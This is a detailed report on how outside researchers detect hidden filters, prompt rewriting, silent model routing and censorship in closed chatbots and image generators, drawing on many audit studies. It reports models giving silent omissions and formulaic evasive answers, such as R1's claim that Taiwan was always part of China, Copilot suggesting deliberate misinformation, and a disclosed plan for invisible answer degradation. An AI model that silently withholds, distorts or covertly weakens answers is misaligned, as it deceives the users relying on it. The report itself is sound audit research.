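# How outside researchers audit the hidden filters and biases of closed generative models

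## What happens between a prompt and an output

Generative models are programs that produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and other companies sell access to such models but keep private the weights (the learned numbers used to compute the output), the training data and the surrounding software. Models kept private in this way are called closed. Outsiders can send them requests and examine what comes back. An audit is a planned test of such a system by someone who did not build it, meant to answer a stated question about its behaviour, such as whether it draws most doctors as men.

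The model is one program in a chain that turns a prompt into an output. The provider puts its standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. Another program may reword the prompt, a filter may block it, or a routing step may send it to a different model from the one the user picked. A second filter may withhold the model's output before the app displays it. Services differ in which of these steps they use and in what order.

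### An image request in 2023

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for an image generator built into ChatGPT, describes one such chain layer by layer. The generator is no longer current, but its layers are still the easiest to follow.

Suppose a ChatGPT user in October 2023 asked for "a portrait of a veterinarian", one of the card's examples. The request went to GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, along with a system prompt that the app did not display. Classifiers, models trained to sort permitted content from forbidden, scanned the conversation for violations of OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT also had its own safeguards, which made it decline some image requests. Whether the classifiers or these safeguards blocked a request, the user got a refusal.

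A request for a picture of a veterinarian would set off neither check. GPT-4 then rewrote the prompt, partly to add detail that would improve the picture and partly to enforce policy. OpenAI had it remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects generically, and specify people's traits where the user had left them open. OpenAI tuned how it specified traits after an early trial produced images of people who were mostly white, young and female. The image model therefore received a description of a veterinarian with traits the user had never typed. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach, and the rewritten prompt replaced his name with "a political leader". In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, Salvaggio (2023) objected that users often got no sign of the change. They could reasonably assume that the picture was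 made from their own words.

Blocklists of forbidden terms caught some other requests. After the model had drawn the image, another classifier checked it for nudity and sexual content. If it found any, the service could send the prompt back to the model with a flag that steered the second attempt away from it. The user would see only the second image and have no reason to suspect that the prompt had been run twice.

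OpenAI also measured how many requests each layer refused. It took 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, including its output filter, refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one. An outsider running the same test would have seen roughly 63% of the requests fail, but not which layer refused them.

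The steps also depended on how a user reached the model. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, had different safeguards in some cases and could give different results. Microsoft sold DALL·E 3 through its own cloud service until March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page, the service rewrote prompts before filtering, and customers could not switch the rewriting off. The service returned the rewritten prompt and, if the filter blocked a request, reported the category and severity of the flagged content.

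### What image services disclose now

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a recent version of the chain, though OpenAI has since released a card for version 2.6. A language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the image generator, and the system refuses requests that violate it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all text and images going into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it.

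To test the whole system, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, the system blocked 21.9% of them, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The other 77.0% produced harmless images. Results varied widely by subject. The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and 9.2% of the political ones, and nine in ten political prompts produced an acceptable image.

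An auditor can't tell from the card what produced that large harmless share. Prompt rewriting, the model's training, and the mildness of some of the original prompts may each have contributed, and the card does not show how much. It also gives a single figure for blocked requests, whereas the 2023 card separated ChatGPT's refusals from the image component's.

Prompt rewriting is also still in use. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that the main language model automatically revises image prompts "for improved performance", and that programmers can read the result in a field called "revised_prompt". In OpenAI's example, the user requests a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the model adds that both animals should be "cute and friendly" and drawn in a "heartwarming style".

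In late 2024, Gao, Chen and colleagues collected the moderation policies of 14 text and image tools, including Midjourney, Gemini and ChatGPT, for *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025). The policies covered what the companies forbid, how they detect violations and what happens to users who break the rules, but usually lacked detail on how any of this works in practice. They were spread across terms of service, usage policies and help pages.

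### A chat request

For example, someone might select Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, in the Claude app and type a question about virus biology.

The system prompt comes first, and Anthropic is fairly open about its own. It posts the core prompts for its website and phone apps in Anthropic's *System prompts*, and notes that updates to them do not apply to the API. A researcher who tests Claude through the API is therefore testing it without instructions that shape what website and app users get. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared successive versions of the prompt and found a long addition that forbids reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books.

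He also found that Claude could recite rules for ending an abusive conversation, although the published prompt no longer contained any. When he asked where the rules came from, Claude said that the service adds further blocks of instructions for each tool or feature in use. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, since models make things up, but the rules had to come from somewhere other than the published prompt.

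The input filters run next. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Fable for a restricted task. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they check memory, files and web search results as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic deliberately made the biology filter broad. If it flags the virus question, the service routes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and runs it again. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The service blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning without providing a substitute answer. A filter can also stop a reply partway through, leaving the user with the part already sent.

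A programmer who sends the same question through the API sees a different result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the API switches models only if the developer has set it up to do so. By default, the request fails and the response includes a categorized reason for the refusal. This gives an auditor more information than the app does, but it does not show what an ordinary user would see.

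Routing can be much harder to notice than this. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router for sensitive and emotional topics. The router sent single messages to a different model and then switched the conversation back. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users otherwise got no notification, so the switch was visible only to people who already suspected it.

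### What counts as hidden

A feature of a service is hidden from a person if it affects the outputs the person gets, and the person cannot learn from the service's responses or the company's published documents that the feature exists, whether it acted on a given request, or how it works. A feature can be hidden in one of these respects and open in the others, and it can be hidden even if the company did not intend to hide it.

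A company may announce that it filters violent images and show a clear message when it refuses a request, but keep the filter's criteria secret. Gao and colleagues' findings suggest that much of the industry does this.

A revised prompt may be visible to programmers but hidden from app users, so the definition of "hidden" has to specify from whom. Even programmers see only the rewritten prompt, and the instructions used to rewrite it may remain secret.

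A skew that nobody has noticed, even at the company, still counts as hidden under the definition, although no one is concealing it. A law or public outcry can force a company to publish its filter rules, but somebody has to measure an unnoticed skew before the company can disclose it.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page system card that the model would give weakened help with building frontier language models. According to the original passage, quoted in Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but the service would make the answer worse by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal computations or applying a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Although the policy was public, a user who received a poor answer could not tell whether the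 service had deliberately weakened it or the model had made an ordinary mistake.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers protested and the company gave way within about a day. Flagged requests would visibly go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), was that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take time to build, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and ship sooner. This is a real engineering argument, but it also means that companies have a commercial incentive to hide safeguards.

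### Filters, rewrites and biases

A filter stops a prompt or withholds an output. A rewrite changes the wording of a request but lets it through. A bias is a pattern across many outputs in which some kinds of people, views or subjects appear more or less often, or are portrayed differently, than a stated standard would suggest. Researchers can, at least in principle, detect a filter or a rewrite from a single request, but they need a collection of outputs to detect a bias, because any one picture of a male doctor is unremarkable.

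The three interact, and a filter can create a bias. In one documented case, OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image models. Women were over-represented in those images, so the filter removed a disproportionate share of the pictures of women, and a model trained on the remaining data was biased against generating them. OpenAI said the filtering classifier might also have learned a bias. For DALL·E 3, it loosened the broad filters and relied more on narrow ones for the worst content, in part to reduce this effect.

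The people in early DALL·E 3 images were disproportionately white, young and female, and OpenAI used prompt rewriting to vary them. There is evidence that DALL·E 2 had already added words to prompts for the same purpose. DALL·E 3's rewriting also produced odd results. A request for tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom returned an image with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potatoes.

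Filters on requests can presumably do the same thing. Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women. He inferred that prompts about women were more likely to produce pornographic images and that the safeguards therefore blocked them more often. The inference is plausible, but he could not inspect the filter.

### What an outsider can get at

What an auditor can observe directly, rather than infer, depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights and internal computations and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. For instance, an auditor might see the probabilities that the model assigned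 to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and, for the purposes of this report, filter rules and logs.

An independent researcher normally has black-box access and whatever outside-the-box information the company chooses to publish, such as system cards and core system prompts. Casper and colleagues think this is too little, and point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot test a filter separately from the model.

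The basic audit method predates generative models. Social scientists who wanted to detect discrimination could not see how employers and landlords made decisions, just as outside auditors cannot see inside a closed model. They sent out pairs of applications that matched in everything except, say, a name suggesting the applicant's race, and compared the replies. In 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*, by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, proposed adapting such audits to internet platforms. Auditors of generative models use pairs of prompts that differ in only one element, called counterfactual pairs, so that they can attribute a difference in the outputs to that element.

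The DALL·E 3 system card compares two prompts that differ by one word. Both describe an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, but the second adds the word "Japanese". The man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him both changed. OpenAI could make this comparison because it knew what text had reached the image model. Someone typing the same two prompts into ChatGPT would not know that. The rewriting step might turn a one-word difference into a twenty-word difference, and those twenty words would vary from run to run. An auditor therefore has to repeat each pair many times and save all the revised prompts if the service returns them.

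## Telling an added filter from a refusal the model has learned

When a chatbot declines to answer, the refusal may come from an added filter, a program that runs alongside the model. Or it may be a learned refusal, which the model writes because its developer trained it to turn down or sidestep such requests.

As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. This changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so learned refusals are not the detachable safety layer over a neutral model that people often imagine.

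A company can change an added filter overnight, and can use it in one product but not another. A learned refusal is part of the model's weights, so another firm that builds a product on those weights gets the refusal too, perhaps without knowing it. An auditor who mistakes a filter for a learned refusal will expect to find it in every product built on the model, though it may exist in only one app and may be gone next month.

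Many services use both added filters and learned refusals. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, point out that Chinese law requires chat services to keep forbidden political content out of their answers. They argue that trained refusals are not reliable enough for this, so providers have fallen back on filters like those Chinese messaging apps have used for years.

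### The outward signs

Identical wording is probably the first sign of an added filter that users notice. In July 2024, Microsoft's Copilot answered many election questions with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" and directed users to Bing. Language models usually vary their phrasing, so a message that is identical each time suggests that ordinary software inserted it.

But a model can also learn to refuse in a fixed sentence, without an added filter. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using its published weights instead of the company's app. Some of its refusals still ended with the stock phrase "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses." To test how much training this takes, they mixed ten identically worded refusals about Taiwan into 1,000 training examples for a much smaller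 model. That model then refused or evaded 98.5% of 200 Taiwan questions it had not seen before. With ten evasive answers in varied wording, the figure was 82%, so a fixed sentence seems, if anything, easier to learn.

Sending the same prompt several times is of limited help, because only some filters give consistent results. A filter on prompts checks identical text each time and should give the same result. Ablove and colleagues sent every query to five Chinese chat services five times, and the four services that relied on prompt filters blocked exactly the same Chinese-language queries in every round. A filter on outputs checks a newly written answer each time, so its results can vary. Output filters blocked 349 queries at least once, but only 29 of those in all five rounds. Filtering on image services can also vary. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) kept duplicates in its analysis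 of accepted and rejected DALL·E 3 prompts because the moderation system did not always make the same decision.

A refusal may therefore come from a filter even if it is inconsistent, or from the model even if it is consistent. When Naseh and colleagues put 30 questions to R1 on each of 96 sensitive topics, it refused or evaded every question on 66 of the topics. The questions were all different, but a model that refuses this uniformly would presumably also be very consistent when asked the same question repeatedly.

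An error code is better evidence of an added filter because it comes from the software around the model, not the model itself. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent DeepSeek's API requests about 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Four requests failed with the message "Content Exists Risk", which leaves little doubt that a filter blocked them. Eight more returned empty replies, which are harder to classify because a filter may have deleted the answer or the server may have been overloaded.

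Auditors have to count blocked inputs separately. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini to rate material from TikTok. The safety layer blocked about 1.1% of the inputs, and a smaller number failed through empty responses or network errors. The blocks were concentrated in a few categories, above all nudity, where the rate was about 4.8%, so the audit undercounted the material it was looking for. Even a code that mentions content moderation is limited evidence of an added filter, because a service could generate it after detecting a refusal in the model's own output. The code shows that software intervened, but the model might have refused anyway.

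A very fast refusal suggests a filter on prompts, which can respond before the model has written a word, but refusals are short, and short replies arrive quickly whatever produced them. R1 is an extreme case because it normally writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers but skips it on the China questions it refuses, even when it runs without DeepSeek's software. Server load also affects speed, and an output filter may cause a slow refusal, since the model has to write something before the filter can reject it. Timing is not very useful unless the auditor compares refusals with other short replies from the same service at about the same time.

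If an answer appears on the screen and then vanishes, software other than the model must have removed it, because a chat model writes its answer piece by piece and cannot delete what the app has already displayed. Ablove and colleagues saw services partly or fully write an answer and then replace it with an error message, so the model had evidently not refused in those cases. But a dropped connection or a server fault can also wipe out a half-written reply, so the auditor should check how often this happens with harmless questions.

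The code of a web page sometimes also contains traces of an added filter. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbots* that Copilot's page placed ordinary answers in an element called "ac-textBlock" and stock refusals in one called "meta-disclaimer". They took this as a sign that a layer on Microsoft's servers was replacing the answers. That reading is reasonable, but the label concerns how the page displays a message, and a programmer might well use the same element for a refusal that began in the model.

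### Election questions in ten languages

Romano and colleagues had another reason to think they were dealing with an added filter, because they had seen it introduced. Several of them work at AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. In spring 2024, AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked chatbots for campaign advice on the coming European Parliament election. Copilot's suggestions included spreading "deliberately incorrect information" about the EU through anonymous channels. Nieuwsuur told the companies. When the team repeated its ten prompts in late April, Gemini refused them all, and Microsoft soon introduced a similar block in Copilot.

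The team then measured how evenly the new blocks worked. It published the results in the July 2024 report and again in a book chapter, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* by Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025). The rates differ slightly between the two for some languages, and the rates by language below come from the chapter.

The researchers wrote 100 questions a voter might ask, without trying to trick the chatbot. Half concerned the 2024 European election and half the US presidential election. Twenty questions in each half matched questions in the other except for a detail such as "EU" or "US". The researchers translated all 100 from English into nine other languages, had native speakers check the translations, and sent each of the resulting 1,000 prompts to Copilot twice. They sent all 2,000 queries on 17 and 18 July 2024 through internet addresses in the Netherlands, so that location would not affect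 the results.

According to the 2024 report, Copilot blocked 502 of 1,000 queries about the European election and 542 of 1,000 about the American one. The rate depended heavily on language. For the European election, Copilot blocked 93% of the prompts in English and 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. The researchers suspected that less widely spoken languages got less protection, but this does not explain the low rate for German, which is widely spoken. They could not tell whether the differences came from missing data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft.

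Learned refusals can also be uneven, as with R1, so such unevenness doesn't prove that a model has a crude added filter, such as a list of English keywords. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 refuses or evades, then translated them. R1 also refused or evaded 99.6% of them in Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Some drop was likely because they had chosen prompts that R1 refused or evaded in English, but this can hardly explain the gap between Chinese and Farsi.

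To find out what triggered Copilot's block, the AI Forensics team also used counterfactual pairs. They took ten questions about each election, in five languages, and changed only the name of the place or office. They replaced "EU" with "European", "European parliamentary", "Euro" or "European Union", and varied "US" in a similar way. In the 2024 report, Copilot blocked 81% of the questions with "European parliamentary" and 62% of the same questions with "Euro". For the American set, the rate ranged from 84% with plain "US" to 98% with "US presidential". The block evidently depended on wording as well as subject. Each percentage comes from only about 50 prompts, though, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

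The chapter also compares the two sets overall: Copilot blocked 91% of the American versions and 71.8% of the European ones. This is weaker evidence of a bias toward US elections than it looks, because six of the ten questions in each set were specific to one election, so the sets differed in more than the election they named. In the main test, where 20 questions matched, the overall gap between the two elections was only 2 percentage points. The gap was larger in Dutch, where Copilot blocked 45% of the matched questions about the US election and 25% of those about the EU election.

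Every prompt was sent twice to check whether the blocking was consistent, but two attempts can easily miss inconsistency. A filter that blocks a prompt nine times out of ten will still give the same result on both attempts 82% of the time.

The researchers ran a smaller test on Gemini and ChatGPT, typing in 20 of the questions by hand in five languages, for 100 prompts per chatbot. Gemini blocked all but two, both German requests for the latest election news, which it answered with mostly unrelated YouTube Music links. ChatGPT had no visible election filter. It sometimes said it lacked the information, but users could continue the conversation, whereas Gemini's refusals ended it. The researchers also sent their ten original campaign prompts to Google's models through the API. None triggered the election block, even though the Gemini app had blocked all ten. Apps and APIs can differ in other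 ways, but this is good evidence that the block was not in the models' weights.

Three months later the team put 50 of the European questions to Copilot again, by hand, in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. It now blocked about 30% in all four languages. The rate for Dutch had been 28% in July, so the rates had converged mainly because those for English and Polish had fallen. The researchers discovered the change by chance. An unannounced shift of this size in three months fits an added filter, although Microsoft could also have replaced the underlying model in the meantime.

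Stanusch and colleagues think Copilot should have blocked more. They prefer a strict and consistent block on elections to a chatbot that misinforms voters. For example, when asked whether voting in European elections is compulsory, ChatGPT replied that no member state requires it, although five do. But blocking also has a drawback, because a voter who asked Gemini the same question would have got no answer.

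### When an image service returns nothing

Most image generators can only produce images, so they can't write a refusal. If a developer has trained one to avoid a subject, it produces a picture with the subject missing or wrong. An outright block in an image service therefore usually comes from something around the generator, such as a language model that declines the request before it reaches the generator. It is harder to work out which stage blocked the request.

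Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) made an early attempt in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote 161 prompts about people and situations that attract social stigma, such as illness, obesity, sex work and breastfeeding. They ran each prompt once on Midjourney, DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator) and three systems from Stability AI. The systems blocked or restricted 24.17% of the 805 runs.

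They sorted these cases into six types. In the most common type, the service flagged the prompt as unsafe and generated nothing. In the next, it generated images, classified them as unsafe and withheld them. The other four occurred only on Microsoft's service, which sometimes displayed a black screen, asked for a more specific prompt, blurred the images, or returned fewer than the usual four.

All five systems rejected any prompt that contained the word "nude", even one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Riccio and colleagues concluded that the services were probably matching keywords without regard to context. Missing images are a subtler sign of filtering. When the researchers asked Microsoft's service for portraits of a liberal, a conservative or a socialist president, it returned fewer than the usual four images each time. An output filter that checked each image separately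 and dropped some would produce this result, and a user who did not know to expect four would not notice.

However, the classification is based on what each service displayed, and a service can display the same message for different reasons. Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat their prompts. If a filter's results vary, some of the 161 prompts might have fallen into a different category on another day.

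Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony ran a much larger test in March 2026, reported in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They sent 1,809 prompts meant to produce celebrities, company logos and characters from comics and video games to eleven proprietary models through APIs and to three open models on their own computers. The local models refused nothing, while every proprietary model refused some prompts, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. DALL·E 3 refused 11% and OpenAI's newer GPT Image 1 refused 16%. These rates are not comparable with the 24% from 2024, because the earlier prompts dealt with stigma rather than intellectual property.

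The results from the local models suggest that an image model on its own draws whatever it can, at least on these subjects, and that the refusals come from what companies put around it. Hoag and colleagues also found that when they ranked the models by refusal rate, models from the same company came next to each other. Stability AI's three hosted models had almost identical rates in each category, and a shared filter is a simpler explanation for this than each model having learned its refusals separately.

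The tools for counting refusals have also improved. Riccio and colleagues had to interpret black screens and blurred pictures. All the APIs in the 2026 test returned an error code that distinguished content moderation from other problems, such as too many requests. But the code did not show which rule applied or whether the service had stopped the prompt or discarded a finished image. In this respect, Hoag and colleagues knew less about each refusal than Riccio and colleagues thought they could infer from the screen.

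The three strictest models refused about 80% of prompts that named a character, celebrity or brand, which suggests a list of forbidden names. They also refused some prompts that only described the subject, so a name list can't explain every refusal. Image classifiers are one possible explanation for the others.

Prompts about celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories but produced by far the fewest recognisable results. The developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or trained the models to forget their faces, which would be the image equivalent of a learned refusal. Or the service may have altered the faces after the images were generated. The low number may also be due to the prompts, since some descriptions were too generic for anyone to draw the right actor from them. The automated detector that decided whether an image was recognisable was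 correct only about two-thirds of the time in its own test, which adds to the uncertainty.

Blocked requests can distort an audit even when refusals are not its subject. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) collected images for many countries and retried refused prompts up to five times. Political prompts about countries such as China and Russia were refused far more often than equivalent prompts about Western countries. Keeping only the successful images would have hidden this pattern.

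### The same weights with and without the company's software

The signs so far are all indirect, but a much better test is possible when a company both publishes a model's weights and offers the model as a service. An auditor can run the weights on a private computer, without any of the company's software, and give the same prompts to this local copy and to the company's app. If the local copy answers and the app does not, the company has added something. If the local copy refuses, the model has learned to refuse. If the app refuses too, it may also have a filter, which the model's own refusal would hide.

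DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and reports soon followed that the model avoided political questions about China. Naseh and colleagues wanted to find out how much of this avoidance was in the weights. They first had to exclude questions that any model would refuse. An existing collection of China-related prompts was full of requests for harmful material, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of it. They gathered new questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, discarded those that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept those R1 still would not properly answer. This left the 10,030 prompts mentioned earlier.

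R1 openly refused 2.7% of these prompts. To the other 97.3% it gave a formulaic answer favourable to the Chinese government, again with no reasoning beforehand. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had always been part of China. An auditor who searched only for apologies and error messages would have missed these formulaic answers.

These habits persist wherever R1's weights are run, but a model trained on material from R1 does not necessarily acquire them. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained this way, and they refused or evaded the same prompts at most 0.3% of the time.

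Naseh and colleagues then compared local models with the companies' web chatbots and found that the chatbots refused many questions that the local versions answered. The clearest case was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba rather than DeepSeek. Run locally, it clearly refused 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. The paper gives no refusal rate for the website, so the size of the gap is unknown. Still, with so few local refusals, almost any regular pattern of blocking online must come from outside the weights.

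The best evidence on DeepSeek's own service comes from Ablove and colleagues. In March 2025, they asked the web versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu's chatbot 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They recorded the traffic between the browser and the service to see when each block occurred. Across the five services, they found filters on prompts, web search results and finished answers. DeepSeek's site consistently blocked certain questions at the prompt stage. Baidu's hardly filtered prompts, and 78.6% of its blocks came at the answer stage.

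So DeepSeek has used both methods, since its published weights contain learned refusals and its website had filters on top. But the two studies are not a controlled comparison, because Naseh and colleagues concentrated on R1, while the website that Ablove and colleagues tested was running a different model, DeepSeek-V3, with web search switched on. Naseh and colleagues also tested V3, which refused or evaded about 13% of their prompts. However, they reached it through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a third-party host can add its own filters.

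DeepSeek's API falls somewhere between the local copy and the website. Besides the twelve blocked or empty replies, Qiu and colleagues found 72 topics that R1 discussed in its visible reasoning but whose key terms were all missing from the final answer. The model may have learned to evade these topics, or a hidden step between the reasoning and the answer may be responsible. DeepSeek's technical report does not make clear whether such a step exists. Qiu and colleagues tried to reconstruct what R1 should have said by giving its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and comparing the answers. This can reveal omissions, but V3 isn't a neutral standard because it comes from the same company and behaves in some of the same ways. The count of 72 may also be somewhat too high, because it would include answers that discussed the topic in other words.

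The API seemed to suppress far less than the published weights refuse, probably mostly because the studies define suppression and refusal differently. Naseh and colleagues count a canned patriotic statement about Taiwan as evasion, but it would pass the keyword test because it mentions Taiwan.

A proper comparison between the company's hosted model and a local copy would use the same model version, prompts and sampling settings, with web search off. Even then, it would measure the effect of everything the company adds, not just filters. A system prompt with an instruction to avoid politics would produce the same gap as a filter, since the local copy runs without that prompt.

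An auditor of a fully closed model has no local copy to compare with the service. The API may lack a filter that the app has, as Gemini's did in 2024, but it can't replace a local copy because companies run safeguards on their APIs too, and an auditor can't switch them all off. Hoag and colleagues say that finding out what the safeguards do in the image models they studied would require running the experiment with them on and then off, which only the companies can do. They therefore used "model" to mean the whole deployed system, including its filters, and reported how often that system refused.

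## Measuring what a system refuses or leaves out

Hoag and colleagues could count refusals by error code, because the image services they tested returned one each time. Chatbots mostly reply in prose, and many of their replies are neither a clear answer nor a clear refusal. Before counting anything, an auditor has to decide how much of the request a reply must fulfil, and whether it matters that the user could tell something was missing. Besides a plain full answer, there are five main outcomes:

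- A flat refusal gives the user nothing they asked for and makes this plain.
- A deflection also gives nothing they asked for, but offers something else, such as a list of resources.
- A partial answer gives some of it and makes clear that the rest is missing.
- An answer with an added warning gives all of it, along with a caution.
- A silent omission leaves something out but reads like a complete answer.

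An auditor can usually recognise a refusal or a warning from the reply alone, but has to know what a complete answer would contain to recognise a silent omission. Qiu and colleagues used R1's visible reasoning for this, and auditors can also use a reference text or other models' answers. Even then, the model may have left something out because it didn't know it.

### Borderline answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of a painkiller. If it gives the right figure and adds that people with liver disease should see a doctor, it has fully answered the question with a warning, and the response should not raise the refusal rate. If it only recommends seeing a doctor, it has deflected the question. Warnings are still worth counting separately, since a model might add them more often to questions about some groups of people than others.

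*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) calls a complete refusal "hard moderation" and uses "soft moderation" for a wide range of other replies, including evasions, vague answers, false statements and information buried under disclaimers. In one example, the prompt was a statement that gay people are a burden on society. Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly disagreed and argued that everyone deserves respect. The paper counts this as soft moderation because the model would not engage with the user's opinion. But the user had not requested anything, so it is hard to say what the model withheld.

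The choice of judge had a large effect on the team's measurements of soft moderation. Three language models gave similar totals for flat refusals, between 7.1% and 9.8% of replies. For soft moderation, Gemini and ChatGPT labeled about 16% and 17% of replies, while a classifier the team had trained for the purpose labeled 53.9%.

The team thinks the classifier is the better measure. Two people checked more than 12,000 of its decisions and found 91% correct. However, its training examples of soft moderation included ChatGPT's replies to 102 sensitive prompts, and its examples of normal answers included replies to 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. It may therefore have learned partly to detect sensitive subjects. It can't be relying on subject alone, because it flagged only 13% of the replies that a model without safety training gave to the same sensitive prompts.

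Yes-or-no questions raise a similar problem. A reply that sets out both sides evenly may be more informative than a bare "yes", but it isn't what the user asked for. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) counted such replies as refusals, along with satirical poems that contained nothing negative about their target. These rules are debatable, but reviewers applied them consistently. When pairs of reviewers independently labelled 390 replies, their agreement was 0.964 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

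### Twelve countries and thirteen languages

Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether moderation depends on a user's location and language. They collected 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, many about one country's politics or religion, and translated them into 13 languages. They ran some models on their own computers and reached eight others through APIs, using internet addresses in up to 12 countries. This produced over 700,000 replies from 15 models.

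Hard and soft moderation together affected 17% of replies about politics and 53% of replies to hate speech. The combined rate ranged from 22% in Portuguese to 34% in Zulu. Copilot's election block showed roughly the opposite pattern and was strictest in English. The team suspects that models respond more cautiously in Zulu because their training data contain little of it. The models may also have been worse at interpreting Zulu, which would raise the rate because irrelevant replies and requests for clarification counted as soft moderation.

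The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Russia had the highest rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but the OpenAI and Gemini models were not available there. The Russian figure came from DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last of which had the highest rate of any model in the study. Russia's higher rate may therefore reflect which companies offer their models there.

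A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of replies to statements about German politics when the queries came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. But the team did not repeat its queries, and each figure is based on at most 20 different statements, translated into many languages.

The team also ran DeepSeek-V3 both locally and through the company's API. The paper's results section reports soft moderation at 23.2% locally and 26.8% through the API, but the abstract describes the local copy as stricter. Because of this contradiction, the comparison is poor evidence about what DeepSeek adds to its hosted service.

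### Tracking refusals over time

A single audit cannot show when a company changes its rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that sends the same material to several models every two weeks and publishes the results on a website. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US pollster, and added 20 that Chinese authorities censor heavily. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these 421 topics, saved a fixed version of each and machine-translated them into Chinese.

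The prompt was "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. The researchers therefore had close control over the content and knew exactly what a complete reply should contain. But copying out a long article is an unusual request, and a model that refuses it may still answer questions about the subject.

They found refusals by searching for error codes and stock phrases such as "I cannot repeat". In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chat model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On pages about sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek's model refused about 31% in either language, while GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

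Dai and colleagues say the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 confirms OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. However, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without these, both models' refusal rates would be a little under 1.2%. Length may not have been the real reason in some cases, since GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated more than 380 longer ones. Still, most of the difference between the two models seems to come from how they handle long texts rather than social issues.

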